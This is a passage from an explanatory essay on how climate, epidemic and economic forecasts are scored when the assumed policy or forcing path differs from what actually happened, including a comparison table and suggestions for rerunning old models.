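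The adjustment also showed that Mitchell's 1970 projection had been right for the wrong reasons. Compared with observed warming, it had a skill score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than forecasting no change. After the adjustment, its score fell to 0.41. Like several other early models, it ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made its simulated climate respond too strongly, and it left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. The two errors roughly cancelled. If forcing had followed the path Mitchell assumed, the projected warming would have been too high.

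The improvement from 10 to 14 may partly reflect greater uncertainty. Hausfather and colleagues call a projection consistent if its difference from observations is not statistically significant, and this test is easier to pass when uncertainty is greater. Dividing by forcing adds uncertainty because nobody knows the actual forcing exactly. The average skill score was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some kinds of forcing cause more warming per unit than others, and most of the uncertainty about past forcing comes from aerosols, the fine particles in the air.

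A good model can also fail this test. Hansen's lowest scenario failed the adjusted comparison even though two others from the same model passed. Forcing in that scenario stayed roughly constant after 2000. Because the oceans respond slowly, temperatures can keep rising after forcing levels off, which makes the ratio of warming to forcing too high. The ratio works for paths reasonably close to the one that occurred, but it is a poor guide to how well a model would predict the effects of drastic emissions cuts.

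### Comparing the three fields

| Forecasts | How evaluators handle the wrong path | What they assume | Whether anyone tested it | Paths that never occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks | Estimate its effect on the forecast and remove it | The effect is proportional and stable | Partly, with some evidence of change | Untested |
| Epidemic scenarios | Score the closest scenario | The closest scenario is close enough | For vaccination and variants, but not for distancing | Left out |
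| Short-range epidemic forecasts | Stop before policy can matter | No effect within a few weeks | Not directly | Not forecast |
| Climate | Divide warming by forcing | Warming is proportional to forcing | Supported by earlier studies, but fails when forcing levels off | Tested indirectly if similar to the actual path |

None of these evaluations tests forecast-invariance, which would require comparing outcomes under the same policy after different published forecasts. The case for it has to come from knowledge of each system. That case is strongest for climate, where publishing a forecast does not directly affect the atmosphere, and much weaker for epidemics and economies, where the people whose behaviour produces the outcome can read the forecast and try to anticipate the policy.

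Counting forecasts also overstates how much evidence there is. The Scenario Modeling Hub produced nearly 1.8 million projections, but they all concern one country in one pandemic. The 17 climate projections cover many of the same years, so an unusually warm or cool decade would affect many of their scores at once. More projections for the same period can show which model did best on the path that occurred, but they can't provide the overlap needed to score another path.

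Modellers could reduce the mismatch by rerunning their old models with the policies that actually happened, as Howerton and colleagues suggest for epidemics. This would avoid the choice between imperfect scenarios and wouldn't require effects to be proportional. The modellers would have to leave everything else unchanged, since someone who knows when a wave peaked can easily adjust a model to match. Even then, a model that gave the right number of deaths with boosters could be badly wrong about the number without them.
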